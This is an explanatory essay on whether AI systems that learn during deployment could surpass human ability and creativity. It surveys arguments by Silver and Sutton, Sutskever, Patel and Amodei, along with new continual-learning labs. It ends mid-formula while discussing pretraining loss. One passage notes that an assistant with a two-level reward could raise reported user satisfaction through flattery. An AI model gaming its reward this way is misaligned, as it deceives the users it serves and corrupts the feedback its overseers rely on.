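# Whether Learning from Deployment Can Take AI Beyond Human Ability and Creativity

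## What learning from deployment is, and what exceeding humans would mean

Learning from deployment is any lasting change in an AI system's behaviour that comes from its use after release. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do little of it. Developers train a model and then release it in a fixed form, so a correction that a user makes in one conversation normally doesn't change the model. Researchers usually call the missing ability "continual learning". They disagree about how much it matters, and in particular about whether a system without it can surpass people in ability and originality or will stay near the level of the people whose work it learned from.

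In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told a wide audience that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved in the next few years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the debate that followed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that larger systems of the present kind will end up with something indistinguishable from human learning, so nobody needs to solve continual learning separately.

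Investors have backed people who think learning from deployment is necessary. Fortune (2026) described a group of new laboratories pursuing it, including Adaption Labs, which Sara Hooker co-founded, and Core Automation, which Jerry Tworek started after leaving OpenAI. Whether it is necessary was still an open question in September 2026, when Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why there might be no superintelligent machines in 2036. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a scenario he thought unlikely, in which models become extremely good at whatever people turn into a test or a practice environment but never transfer that skill to the real world and never learn continually.

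### How developers train and release a model

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. Training gradually adjusts them to improve the network's outputs, and what the model learns is stored in them. For a language model, the first and longest stage of training is predicting text, which produces a base model. Later stages shape how the model answers, reasons and uses software tools.

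The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the developer stops changing the weights, so the public gets the same model that the testers examined. If it passes, the results hold until the next version. Freezing also protects the model from its users. Transformer points out that hostile users could easily teach racism to a model that updated itself on every piece of feedback, and even well-meaning users might eventually erase some of what it knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

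A frozen model can still adapt within a conversation, because it works from its context as well as its weights. The context is the text the model is given, including the user's request, attached documents, and the exchange so far. A model shown three examples of an unfamiliar format will often produce a fourth correctly. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. Contexts have since grown very long. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in about two million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 25 novels. But the context is lost when the session ends, and the weights remain unchanged.

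*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) describes a system by its internal state z, which covers its weights, its stored notes and the conversation so far. Given an input x, the system draws its output from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a fully frozen system z never changes, so the same question gets the same distribution of answers at any time and for every user. In a system that learns, experience changes z, which can change that distribution. The change counts as learning from deployment only if it outlasts the session.

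### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, with weights θ. Each action receives a numerical reward r, and training adjusts θ to maximise the expected reward, J(θ) = E[r], averaged over the situations the model meets and the actions it picks. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an example with two actions in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. A program that completes code while a programmer types can either show a suggestion or show nothing. A suggestion receives a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing receives 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. At p = 0.4 this is 0.15, so training makes the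 model more likely to show a suggestion in such situations. At p = 0.1 it is −0.15, so training makes the model less likely to show one. The model doesn't need to be given p, because it tries both actions and training reinforces the one that gives the higher reward on average.

The source of the reward matters most. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a person's opinion of an answer. It may also be grounded, meaning it measures the action's actual effects. The same learning method can work in all three cases, before or after release.

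### Four routes from use to lasting change

The simplest way for a system to learn from deployment is to save notes while its weights stay the same. A chatbot saves facts about a user and looks them up in later sessions; a coding agent keeps a file of instructions and revises it when something goes wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues count this as a level of continual learning. Transformer reserves the word "learning" for changes to the weights, and compares a model with saved notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form memories and tattoos clues on his body. The objection has some merit, since a note helps only when the system retrieves it and can use it. Still, notes do change the system's behaviour, and the change lasts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also stresses a practical advantage, which is that an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows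 how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Developers can also save records of use and train the next version on them. The Oxford group gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant. Programmers use a frozen version for months, then the developer uses their feedback to train a second version, tests it and releases it, and the cycle repeats. The lessons reach the weights late, and only after people have chosen which records to use. For that reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases from their definition of continual learning, though a release that is better because of what users did has still learned from deployment in the wider sense. It is unclear how much developers do this. Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2025 that most providers trained on fixed collections of data or on the work of paid labellers, so the users of one version may contribute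 little to the next.

A third method shortens the cycle from months to hours. The provider releases a model, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result to everyone. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company behind the code editor Cursor does this as often as every five hours. Speed matters because the standard calculation of how to change the weights assumes that the version being trained produced the actions it is learning from (on-policy data). The older the version that produced a record, the less well the record fits that assumption.

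The remaining possibility is to give each customer its own model. Retraining a whole model for every law firm would cost too much, so providers usually train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies a base model without changing its own weights. The start-up Trajectory works this way. Baseten's *Powering Inference for the Continual Learning Era*, a supplier's account of its own product, says it takes roughly an hour to put a finished adapter into live service. The learning itself may be slower, since MediaPost reported weekly retraining, with hourly updates as the goal. Trajectory's customers include Harvey, which makes legal software, and Decagon, which automates customer support. AI Engineer notes that each update has to pass the customer's own tests and approval before it goes live. AI Engineer's *Engram* describes another start-up, Engram, which trains models on an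 organisation's information before anyone asks a question. This overlaps with learning from deployment but is not the same, because a company's existing files don't record how the AI performed.

All four routes were in commercial use in late 2026, on very different scales. Saved notes are an ordinary feature of chatbots and coding agents. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 start-ups built around some form of continual learning. It finds memory and revised instructions spreading well ahead of routine changes to weights, because they are cheap, and easy to inspect or undo. Periodic retraining fits into the normal release cycle. Rapid updates to a shared model remain rare. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, quoted by Tessl, attributes them to a "tiny elite" of firms and names Cursor and Cognition. Customer-specific weights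 are a new business, but OpenAI is closing the service through which customers trained their own versions of its models. According to its *Deprecations*, the service closed to new organisations in May 2026 and will take no new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

### Practice and problem-solving

Two other kinds of learning also go beyond imitating human text, and people often wrongly credit their successes to learning from deployment.

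One is practice in simulators before release. A developer builds an artificial setting, such as a copy of a software project with a fault in it, and the model tries thousands of repairs, which are rewarded according to an automatic check. Jackson and colleagues call this the main way of training coding models and say that it has worked very well, but that its weakness is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had no users, became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. Simulator practice is full trial and error, but the experience comes from a setting that the developer built.

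The other is learning on a single problem while solving it. A system makes many attempts at, say, one open question in mathematics, scores each attempt automatically, and uses the scores to guide the next ones. Sometimes it only keeps a list of its best attempts, and sometimes it updates its weights, which is one meaning of "test-time training". (Lawfare uses that phrase as a synonym for continual learning, which blurs the difference.) The system may find something remarkable this way, but if its operators then discard the updated weights, it starts the next problem with the same model as before. The system has learned from deployment only if something carries over to later work.

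### What "beyond human" could mean

"Human level" can refer to at least three standards. The lowest is the average person, who cannot translate Finnish or read an X-ray, so it is easy to pass on most specialised tasks. The second is a working expert, such as the radiologist on duty or the translator a publisher would hire. This standard is much harder to meet, and it is the relevant one for most economic purposes. The highest is the best person ever. Chess programs passed these standards in order over several decades, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997.

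A claim that AI is "stuck near human level" can be false by one of these standards and true by another. Anyone making the claim also needs to specify which ability they mean. Models already hold far more factual knowledge than any individual and write faster than anyone can type, but this breadth and speed don't show whether a model can do something that the best specialist, given enough time, could not.

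Psychologists commonly require a creative product to be both new and valuable. Measuring only one of these is misleading, since a random string of letters is almost certainly new and a perfect copy of a good proof is valuable, but neither is creative. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A student who rediscovers a theorem is creative in the first sense, but going beyond human creativity requires ideas that are new in history.

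In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Boden also distinguished three ways of reaching a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image or a scientific analogy does. In exploratory creativity, a person works within a conceptual space, Boden's term for a style of thought with its own rules, and finds something there that nobody had reached, such as a new fugue or an unexpected line in a known chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, which makes possible ideas that the old rules excluded. Arnold Schoenberg did this when he composed without a home key, and so did the mathematicians who dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found other consistent geometries.

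The distinction matters for learning by reward because a reward has to come from some existing measure of value. Inside a known space that measure may be excellent, as it is when a proof can be checked for validity. But changing the space can make the measure unsuitable. Listeners who judged Schoenberg by the rules of tonal harmony, for example, would have scored him badly. So a system that explores a space brilliantly might still fail to transform it. The boundaries are not sharp, however, and people can disagree about whether a surprising proof explores mathematics or changes it.

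Learning from deployment would clearly have taken AI beyond people if a system gained, by learning in use, an ability or idea that no person had. Showing this requires evidence both that no person had it and that learning in use produced it. The first requires comparing an ability with that of the best people in the field, or an idea with everything on record. The natural test of the second is to keep a frozen copy of the system from before the learning and give both versions the same tasks. If the frozen copy does equally well, the ability or idea came from earlier training. If only the updated version succeeds, we still need to check whether its users already knew the answer and passed it on. A model that picked up the best tricks of ten thousand programmers might outperform every one of them without having any idea that was new to all of them. That would be superhuman ability by the highest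 of the three standards, but it would leave open whether AI can exceed human creativity.

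## The case that AI must learn in use to surpass people

In April 2025, two prominent researchers in reinforcement learning explained why they think imitating people will not be enough. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the modern form of the field. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that AI systems will soon learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

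1. Imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but in many important fields it probably can't go further.
2. The most valuable new knowledge, such as a theorem nobody has proved, is missing from human data because no human has it yet.
3. If people reward an action by judging it beforehand, a system can't discover strategies that those people fail to appreciate.
4. To surpass people, a system therefore needs data that it produces by acting, and rewards that depend on what its actions bring about.

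Silver and Sutton hedge their forecast about imitation with "likely". They add that developers had nearly exhausted the best human data in mathematics, coding and science. They argue that a fixed method of generating synthetic data wouldn't help for long because the system would outgrow it. Data from a system's own actions don't have this problem, because a stronger system attempts harder tasks and so produces more advanced data to learn from.

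A model trained on human data might make new discoveries. New knowledge is missing from that data almost by definition, but everything needed to derive it can be present. For example, a model that has read all the relevant papers might combine their results to prove a new theorem.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about judges. Silver and Sutton compare two ways of judging a cake recipe. An expert can read it and predict whether the cake will be good, which they call prejudgement, or someone can eat the cake and report whether it was good. The eater's report is a grounded reward because it measures an effect of the recipe, even though it comes from a human. A system trained on the expert's verdicts will never settle on a recipe that tastes wonderful but sounds wrong to the expert.

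The height of this ceiling depends on the field. It is set by what the judges can recognise, which may be far above what they can do themselves. A mathematician can often follow a proof she would never have found, so she can judge work well beyond her own ability. A doctor can tell much less from the formula of a new drug, because whether it works only becomes clear when patients take it.

None of this yet shows that a system must learn after release. Silver and Sutton's main examples of success, AlphaZero and DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, both learned in artificial settings before anyone used them. Silver and Sutton extend the argument to the real world by explaining why such methods didn't spread more widely. They say simulators pose closed problems with one precisely defined reward, whereas real problems are open-ended and have many rewards that are hard to define.

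### Four changes and a two-level reward

Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to change in four ways. First, they expect systems to work in long streams of experience rather than short conversations. A health assistant connected to a wearable device could follow a person's sleep, activity and diet for months and adjust its advice as trends appeared. It could also recommend something that did no good this week if it would help later. A system designed only to answer the current question would not take that later benefit into account.

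AI agents will also act and observe beyond dialogue. A scientific agent might read environmental sensors, operate a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. Its rewards will be based on measurements, such as the tensile strength of a new material or the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

The remaining change is in how models reason. Developers have mostly trained models to think in human language and to reach answers that human experts accept. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and they worry that models will inherit human mistakes. A model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have attributed a physical problem to spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these explanations by making predictions and running experiments. An AI system could do something similar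 with a world model, a learned model that predicts the effects of the system's actions. The health assistant might predict how a person's heart rate would respond to joining a gym or listening to a health podcast, compare the prediction with what happened, and correct the model.

Grounded rewards raise an obvious difficulty, which is that nobody wants an assistant that maximises a single number such as steps walked. Silver and Sutton's answer is a reward with two levels. Suppose a user asks for help to "improve my fitness". A neural network turns that goal into a formula, which in a simple case might be

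r = a × (fall in resting heart rate) + b × (hours of sleep) + c × (steps taken).

At the lower level, the assistant learns by trial and error which advice makes r largest, while a, b and c stay fixed. At the upper level, the user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts a, b and c to raise that satisfaction. If c starts too high, for example, the assistant may learn to recommend long walks late at night. The step count goes up, but the user sleeps badly and complains, so the system lowers c or raises b. Because the device takes measurements all day, occasional feedback from the user can direct a great deal of automatic learning.

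Silver and Sutton present this only as a sketch. They report no experiment with it and say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They don't explain what would stop an assistant from raising reported satisfaction by flattery, which would be reward hacking at the upper level.

The scheme also makes human opinion the final measure again. The user gives that opinion after seeing some results, which is better than prejudgement, but a health regime that makes someone miserable now and healthier in twenty years would still score badly. Some of the signals that Silver and Sutton list as grounded are also limited. Exam results could lead an assistant to a way of teaching Spanish that no teacher has thought of, but they measure only what examiners already know how to test. Likes measure popularity more than quality.

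### A fast learner with many copies

Ilya Sutskever bases his case on the speed of learning. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models apply what they learn to new situations far less well than people do. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He added that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each manoeuvre.

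Sutskever applies this to the definition of superintelligence. He argues that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go, so no human matches the common picture of superintelligence as a finished mind that can already do every job. He would release something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little and is eager to learn, and send it off to become a programmer or a doctor. The release would include a period of trial and error.

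This makes part of his conclusion true by definition. A frozen model that treated patients better than any doctor would clearly be superhuman at medicine, even though it would not be the fast learner he describes. His more substantial claim is that the present approach will "go some distance and then peter out" because models generalise badly. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them freely, and he guessed that a system that could learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

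Dwarkesh Patel then offered an argument that such a system would overtake people even if nobody improved its design:

1. A model can learn a job about as well as a capable person can.
2. Copies of it can work in every kind of job at the same time.
3. The developer can combine what all the copies learn in a single model.
4. People can't merge their minds, and nobody lives long enough to master every occupation.
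5. The combined model would therefore have a range of skills that no person could match.

All the gain here comes from learning in parallel and then pooling the results, so the learning method can stay the same. This differs from an intelligence explosion, in which each version of an AI system builds a better one.

It is uncertain whether developers can pool what AI systems learn in use. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel grants that merging many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one user's set, but he expects that someone will solve the problem "in due time". He also predicts that AI systems will become more varied as they learn from different experiences. Merging would need to preserve what is useful in that variety while combining it into one set of weights.

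Sutskever accepted that a single company could in principle put a copy of its AI in every job, but had a strong intuition that this wouldn't happen. He expected competition to produce specialists. A company that had used a lot of computing power and experience to become excellent at litigation would be hard to catch, so its rivals would choose to excel at something else. He also expected diminishing returns from copies of the same mind. Asked how much a million copies of himself would help research, he said "you want people who think differently".

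Even if merging works perfectly, a model could gain breadth across jobs without gaining new ideas. A model that had learned accountancy, surgery and plumbing to the level of a good practitioner would have more skills than any person in history, but people would already have each of those skills. The best hope for originality is what Boden called combinational creativity. For example, a system that knew both dentistry and shipbuilding from practice might notice that a coating used in one would solve a problem in the other. That is plausible, but the merging argument gives no reason to expect such links to appear often or to be good.

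### Tasks that nobody can rehearse

Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, notes that models have improved much more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an AI agent has ordered the right item from a shop or submitted a tax return. He lists several likely causes, including a shortage of good visual data. He thinks people underrate one of them, which is that present methods need a task to be repeatable as well as checkable, a property he calls being "grindable".

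A developer can set a thousand agents to work on identical copies of a software project, but can't send them all through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. A task can have either of the two properties without the other, as the table shows (the poem is an added example).

| Task | Can a program check the result? | Can a developer rerun it thousands of times? |
|---|---|---|
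| Repairing software that has good tests | Yes | Yes |
| Buying something from a live website | Yes | Only with a copy of the site |
| Writing a moving poem | No | Yes |
| Winning an election | Yes, after months | No |

Repetition helps separate good decisions from lucky ones. Suppose one choice in an election campaign raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), it would take almost 1,600 runs with the choice and as many without it to show that it helps. A simulator might provide those runs overnight, but a real candidate gets one campaign, with thousands of decisions and a single result.

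Patel's examples include building a business, winning court cases and having a profitable day on the markets. In each, the AI has to deal with people and institutions that react to it, and the outcome may take months or years to arrive. Nobody can reset the world and try again with one action changed. He asks what practice environment could teach an AI to match Lyndon Johnson's skill in politics or Elon Musk's in building a rocket company. He concludes that the information needed for such skills appears only in real use, so an AI has to learn them there.

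He applies this argument only to tasks whose setting can't be faithfully copied, which excludes some that are now hard to repeat. Developers can build copies of Gmail or Slack, for example, and he expects rapid progress in computer use once AI systems can write faithful copies themselves.

Patel's premises also create a problem for his own side. If models need thousands of attempts to learn something, then letting them learn from one company's affairs won't help much, because the company has only one history. He recognises this and treats learning in use and sample efficiency as closely connected problems. Cursor's code-completion model can learn from its users because it receives more than 400 million requests a day, all of which provide evidence about which suggestions programmers accept. Most jobs don't provide nearly as much repeated feedback. Patel suggests ways to get more from scarce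 experience, including self-distillation and practice in simulations that the model builds, but he calls the simulation idea much more speculative.

The people in Patel's examples show that learning from little experience is possible. Johnson had only a few campaigns to learn from, but he brought to them everything he had read, heard and noticed about other people. A model gets a great deal of such material from its training. So practice on other tasks might prepare a model for politics well enough, and Patel calls this an open empirical question. His evidence against it is thin. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei that models may do worse when they serve longer contexts than they trained on, and admits he may be reading too much into it. Trouble with longer text is also quite different from failing to transfer skill from coding to business.

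Patel also complains of waste, saying that between 30% and 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for users and almost none of that work improves the models. He compares a frozen model to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting more case studies but is never allowed to take an internship. He imagines that by the end of 2027, a person might work alongside an AI for a week and then give it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the underlying model would absorb what the AI had learned, so everyone's use would help to improve it.

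By Silver and Sutton's standard, that thumbs up would be grounded only if the person based it on how the work turned out, which they often wouldn't know after a single week. And a model that learned from one rocket company would at best learn what the company's founders learned. To do better, it would need either to learn more than they did from the same events or to pool the experience of many companies, which brings back the difficulties of merging.

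### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton has a more general reason for thinking that learning can never stop, which he and Khurram Javed, his former doctoral student, call the big world hypothesis. They explained it in a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents.
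2. No agent can therefore hold a complete model of the world, and even its best approximations will leave a great deal out.
3. The most useful approximation is one that fits the part of the world the agent is in.
4. An agent must therefore keep learning as it meets new parts of the world.

Javed supports the claim about complexity with the example of the world's two largest AI systems, which couldn't fully model each other because each would be as complex as the other. Making a model bigger therefore wouldn't solve the problem. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) develops the same idea mathematically. Earlier work set an explicit limit on the agent's size, which a sceptic could call arbitrary. This paper makes the agent part of its environment, so the environment constrains it whatever its capacity.

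Sutton and Javed cite the hypothesis to argue against artificial training data, which Sutton called "a big mistake". Someone has to decide which artificial data are worth having, and Javed thinks this makes human expertise the bottleneck. For a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, specialists would need to understand the task well before they could produce suitable data. A drone that learned from its own flights could start without that expertise.

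Their interviewer, Sonya Huang of the investment firm Sequoia, objected that several makers of self-driving cars train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulators and to repair them each time the real cars behaved differently. He accepts simulation but thinks an agent should build its own simulator from experience, so that it can correct the errors without waiting for a person to notice them.

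The hypothesis is a persuasive reason for AI systems to adapt, but a weaker reason to think they must adapt to surpass people. People also have to approximate the same big world, so a frozen system's approximation could still be better than theirs. Chess has far more possible positions than any program can store, yet programs that never learn during a match beat every human player. But the rules of chess stay the same, while companies, languages and diseases change. How much a frozen system loses therefore depends on how quickly its field changes and how much workplaces differ.

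The hypothesis also counts against the merging argument. Javed said that a single system could never learn everything and that there would always be many, each learning from its own experience. He also makes the practical objection that a person who wants to teach a model something specific doesn't want to compete with 100,000 other users over what it learns. Sutton does expect people to copy trained agents so that each copy can continue from where the original stopped. That would spread knowledge from one system to many, but it wouldn't combine what the copies then learned.

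Javed gave this side's most direct answer on creativity. Asked how a machine could know when to abandon an established way of thinking, he said it would have to find, through its own experience, one that predicted better or applied more widely. It couldn't rely on human knowledge, because people would still hold the old view. Scientists who change a field first learn what others know, then form new abstractions and plan with them, and he considers that ability "totally missing" from current systems. This fits Boden's transformational creativity well. But better prediction is a test for science and engineering, and it is unclear what the equivalent test would be in music or fiction.

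### What the new laboratories have shown

Both people who wrote the essay now run companies. In July 2026, Sutton left Keen Technologies, an AI start-up founded by the programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab with Javed. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reports that Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with present technology, because just storing a trillion weights would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

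The laboratory's first research post addresses a much smaller problem, learning from a stream of experience that is mostly noise. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts every weight with the same step size. Sutton's older method, IDBD, gives each weight its own. A weight's step size grows when successive corrections to it go in the same direction and shrinks when they cancel out, as they tend to when the input is noise. Oak Lab's NetworkIDBD extends this method to neural networks. The Next Web reports that in the laboratory's tests, the new method found the real pattern while the standard one fitted the noise. This is relevant to learning from scarce experience, but it is far from an ability that people lack.

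Most of the larger design has not been built. In the abstract of his talk *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton describes an agent that keeps forming new abstractions and whose components all learn continually. On the podcast, he said that nobody in the field had yet built a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, which his own essay with Silver cites, is one. It learned models of chess, Go and Atari games and planned with them. Javed limited the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovers for itself, which makes it easier to defend.

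Javed also warned that the new methods will probably perform worse than existing ones before they perform better, and that large laboratories can't accept such a temporary drop. He may well be right, but then outsiders can learn little from poor early results about whether the approach works. Investors have accepted the risk. Cole (2026), in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*, reports that those two firms and Amplify Partners led a funding round of undisclosed size, which Javed announced in November.

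Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first investment round in European history. In September it took on six senior people it calls co-founders (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II. The company has chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By late 2026, its public record consisted mostly of announcements about funding, staff and computing power.

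Ineffable's stated plan goes further than the essay, in which Silver and Sutton wanted to combine the broad competence that models get from human data with the ability to discover things independently. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe a "superlearner" that would acquire all its knowledge from its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. If it worked, its discoveries would be hard to explain as repetitions of something a person wrote. But AlphaStar and Silver's other game-playing systems got their experience in simulators. If the superlearner also learns in simulators, its success would be evidence for practice before release, unless it also kept improving after deployment.

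## The case that training before release is enough

The large AI laboratories are betting that a model can learn almost everything it needs before release. Patel describes this bet in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, though he doubts it. Developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of practice environments. Tricks that work in only one environment don't help much in the others, so the model should learn general skills, such as working for weeks on an open-ended problem and recovering from its own mistakes. After release, it applies those skills to unfamiliar work and gets the details of each job from its context. If this works, nobody needs to change its weights afterwards.

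Dario Amodei defended the bet in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared it with the early history of language models. OpenAI's GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and learning to predict that fiction better did little to help it predict other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had taught it. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going the same way. Laboratories started with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He said results on a wide variety of these tasks rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling adds about the same number of points.

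Patel asked why companies pay to teach models particular programs such as Slack if a model that can learn during use is coming soon. Amodei answered that the aim is breadth, and that no single environment matters much, just as no single web page matters much in pretraining (the text-prediction stage). That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much breadth is enough. GPT-2's developers could take a ready-made sample of what people write about from the web, but no such sample exists for what people do at work, so developers have to build the tasks.

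### One training run for everyone

Patel estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people. Amodei accepts that the gap is large, since a model reads trillions of words and a person doesn't, but he guesses that "it probably doesn't matter". He thinks the comparison is partly unfair because evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, whereas a model starts with random weights, so its training also has to do some of what evolution did for people.

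The economic argument is that a developer can train a model once and run as many copies as it has computers for, whereas a hospital that trains a surgeon gets only one surgeon. Suppose it costs $100 million to teach a model some skill. Over a billion sessions, that is ten cents a session, so even a very wasteful method can pay for itself. But if only one company needs the skill and uses it in 10,000 sessions, the cost is $10,000 a session. The laboratories therefore need a much cheaper way for a model to learn things that matter to only one customer, and they expect it to learn them from its context.

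### Six months of work in a context window

Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become really useful. According to Patel, the laboratories' answer is that a model could keep those six months in its context. Amodei said of present context lengths, "A million tokens is a lot. That can be days of human learning." He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term".

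If a million tokens corresponds to a week of learning, six months would require a context of about 26 million. Patel mentioned 10 million to 100 million in the interview. Transformer reported that several companies offered one to two million, so the gap is large but not absurd. A full video recording would need far more, because by Patel's figure an hour of video takes up around a million tokens, and six months of eight-hour days would come to about a billion. The proposal is much more plausible if text can capture what the employee learned.

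Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer material and find enough memory to serve them.

The two men disagreed more over whether the information an AI needed would be available for it to read. Patel asked when an AI could match a video editor who had spent six months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei replied that it would study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and the reactions on Twitter, and ask Patel and his staff questions. Patel said he had tried models on simple text tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He said they did "a seven-out-of-ten job", and that he could not help them improve as he would an employee.

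Amodei then pointed to coding. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company, because it can read the whole codebase in one session. Patel objected that a codebase is an unusually complete written memory and few other jobs have one. This is a good objection, because an editor, for example, learns a lot from cuts that the boss rejected, and often nobody writes down why. An AI that did the job for six months could record those rejections itself, but it would need somewhere to store the record.

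Amodei said that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning "may just be enough", without continual learning, to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners. He said "I don't know for sure", but thought that "you get most of the way there without it". He also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and that there was a good chance that "in the next year or two, we also solve that".

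Amodei and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic didn't say in their earlier remarks that AI can do without continual learning either. Transformer quotes Amodei as seeing "some evidence" in August 2025 that it was "not as difficult as it seems", and Douglas as predicting that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. By late 2026, saved notes were common but routine updates to weights were still rare, so whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as satisfying.

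### Notes now, intelligence later

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from early 2026, takes a middle position. It distinguishes having the right information for a job from being intelligent, which includes working out things nobody has told you. It argues that notes can give the current model this information, but that greater intelligence comes only with the next model.

In the essay's scheme, a model that finishes a task writes a short list of facts that every later session should start with, such as the language a customer prefers. It also writes detailed documentation, which stays on disk until the model needs it. Suppose the model reserves half of a million-token context for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens to the short list each time, it fills the other 500,000 tokens in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits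 the notes and shortens them. The essay describes 1,000 tokens per task as very high, and at 1,000 tokens per day the space would last 500 days.

Writing good notes is hard because the model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't know. Using them is hard too. The essay reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored. It proposes training both skills together. After a task, the model writes its notes, and fresh copies use them on further tasks. The reward would be roughly

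R = (combined score on all the tasks) − λ × (length of the notes),

where λ sets the penalty for length. Most of the further tasks would resemble the first, but about 10% would be quite different, to teach the model when to ignore its notes. The essay offers this as a sketch and reports no test of it.

Patel doesn't think notes can pass on a skill. He imagines a music school where each student tries the saxophone once, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student, who has also never played. Those who hold the middle position can answer that the next model can learn the skill in training. But that could take months, and the developer has to know that the skill is worth teaching.

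### Is training before release still advancing?

The middle position depends on each new model being clearly better than the last. OpenAI published unusually direct evidence on this in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other methods harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so developers should track how well their models predict. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. At each point in a text the model hasn't seen, take the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, then average the negative logarithms:

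loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p.

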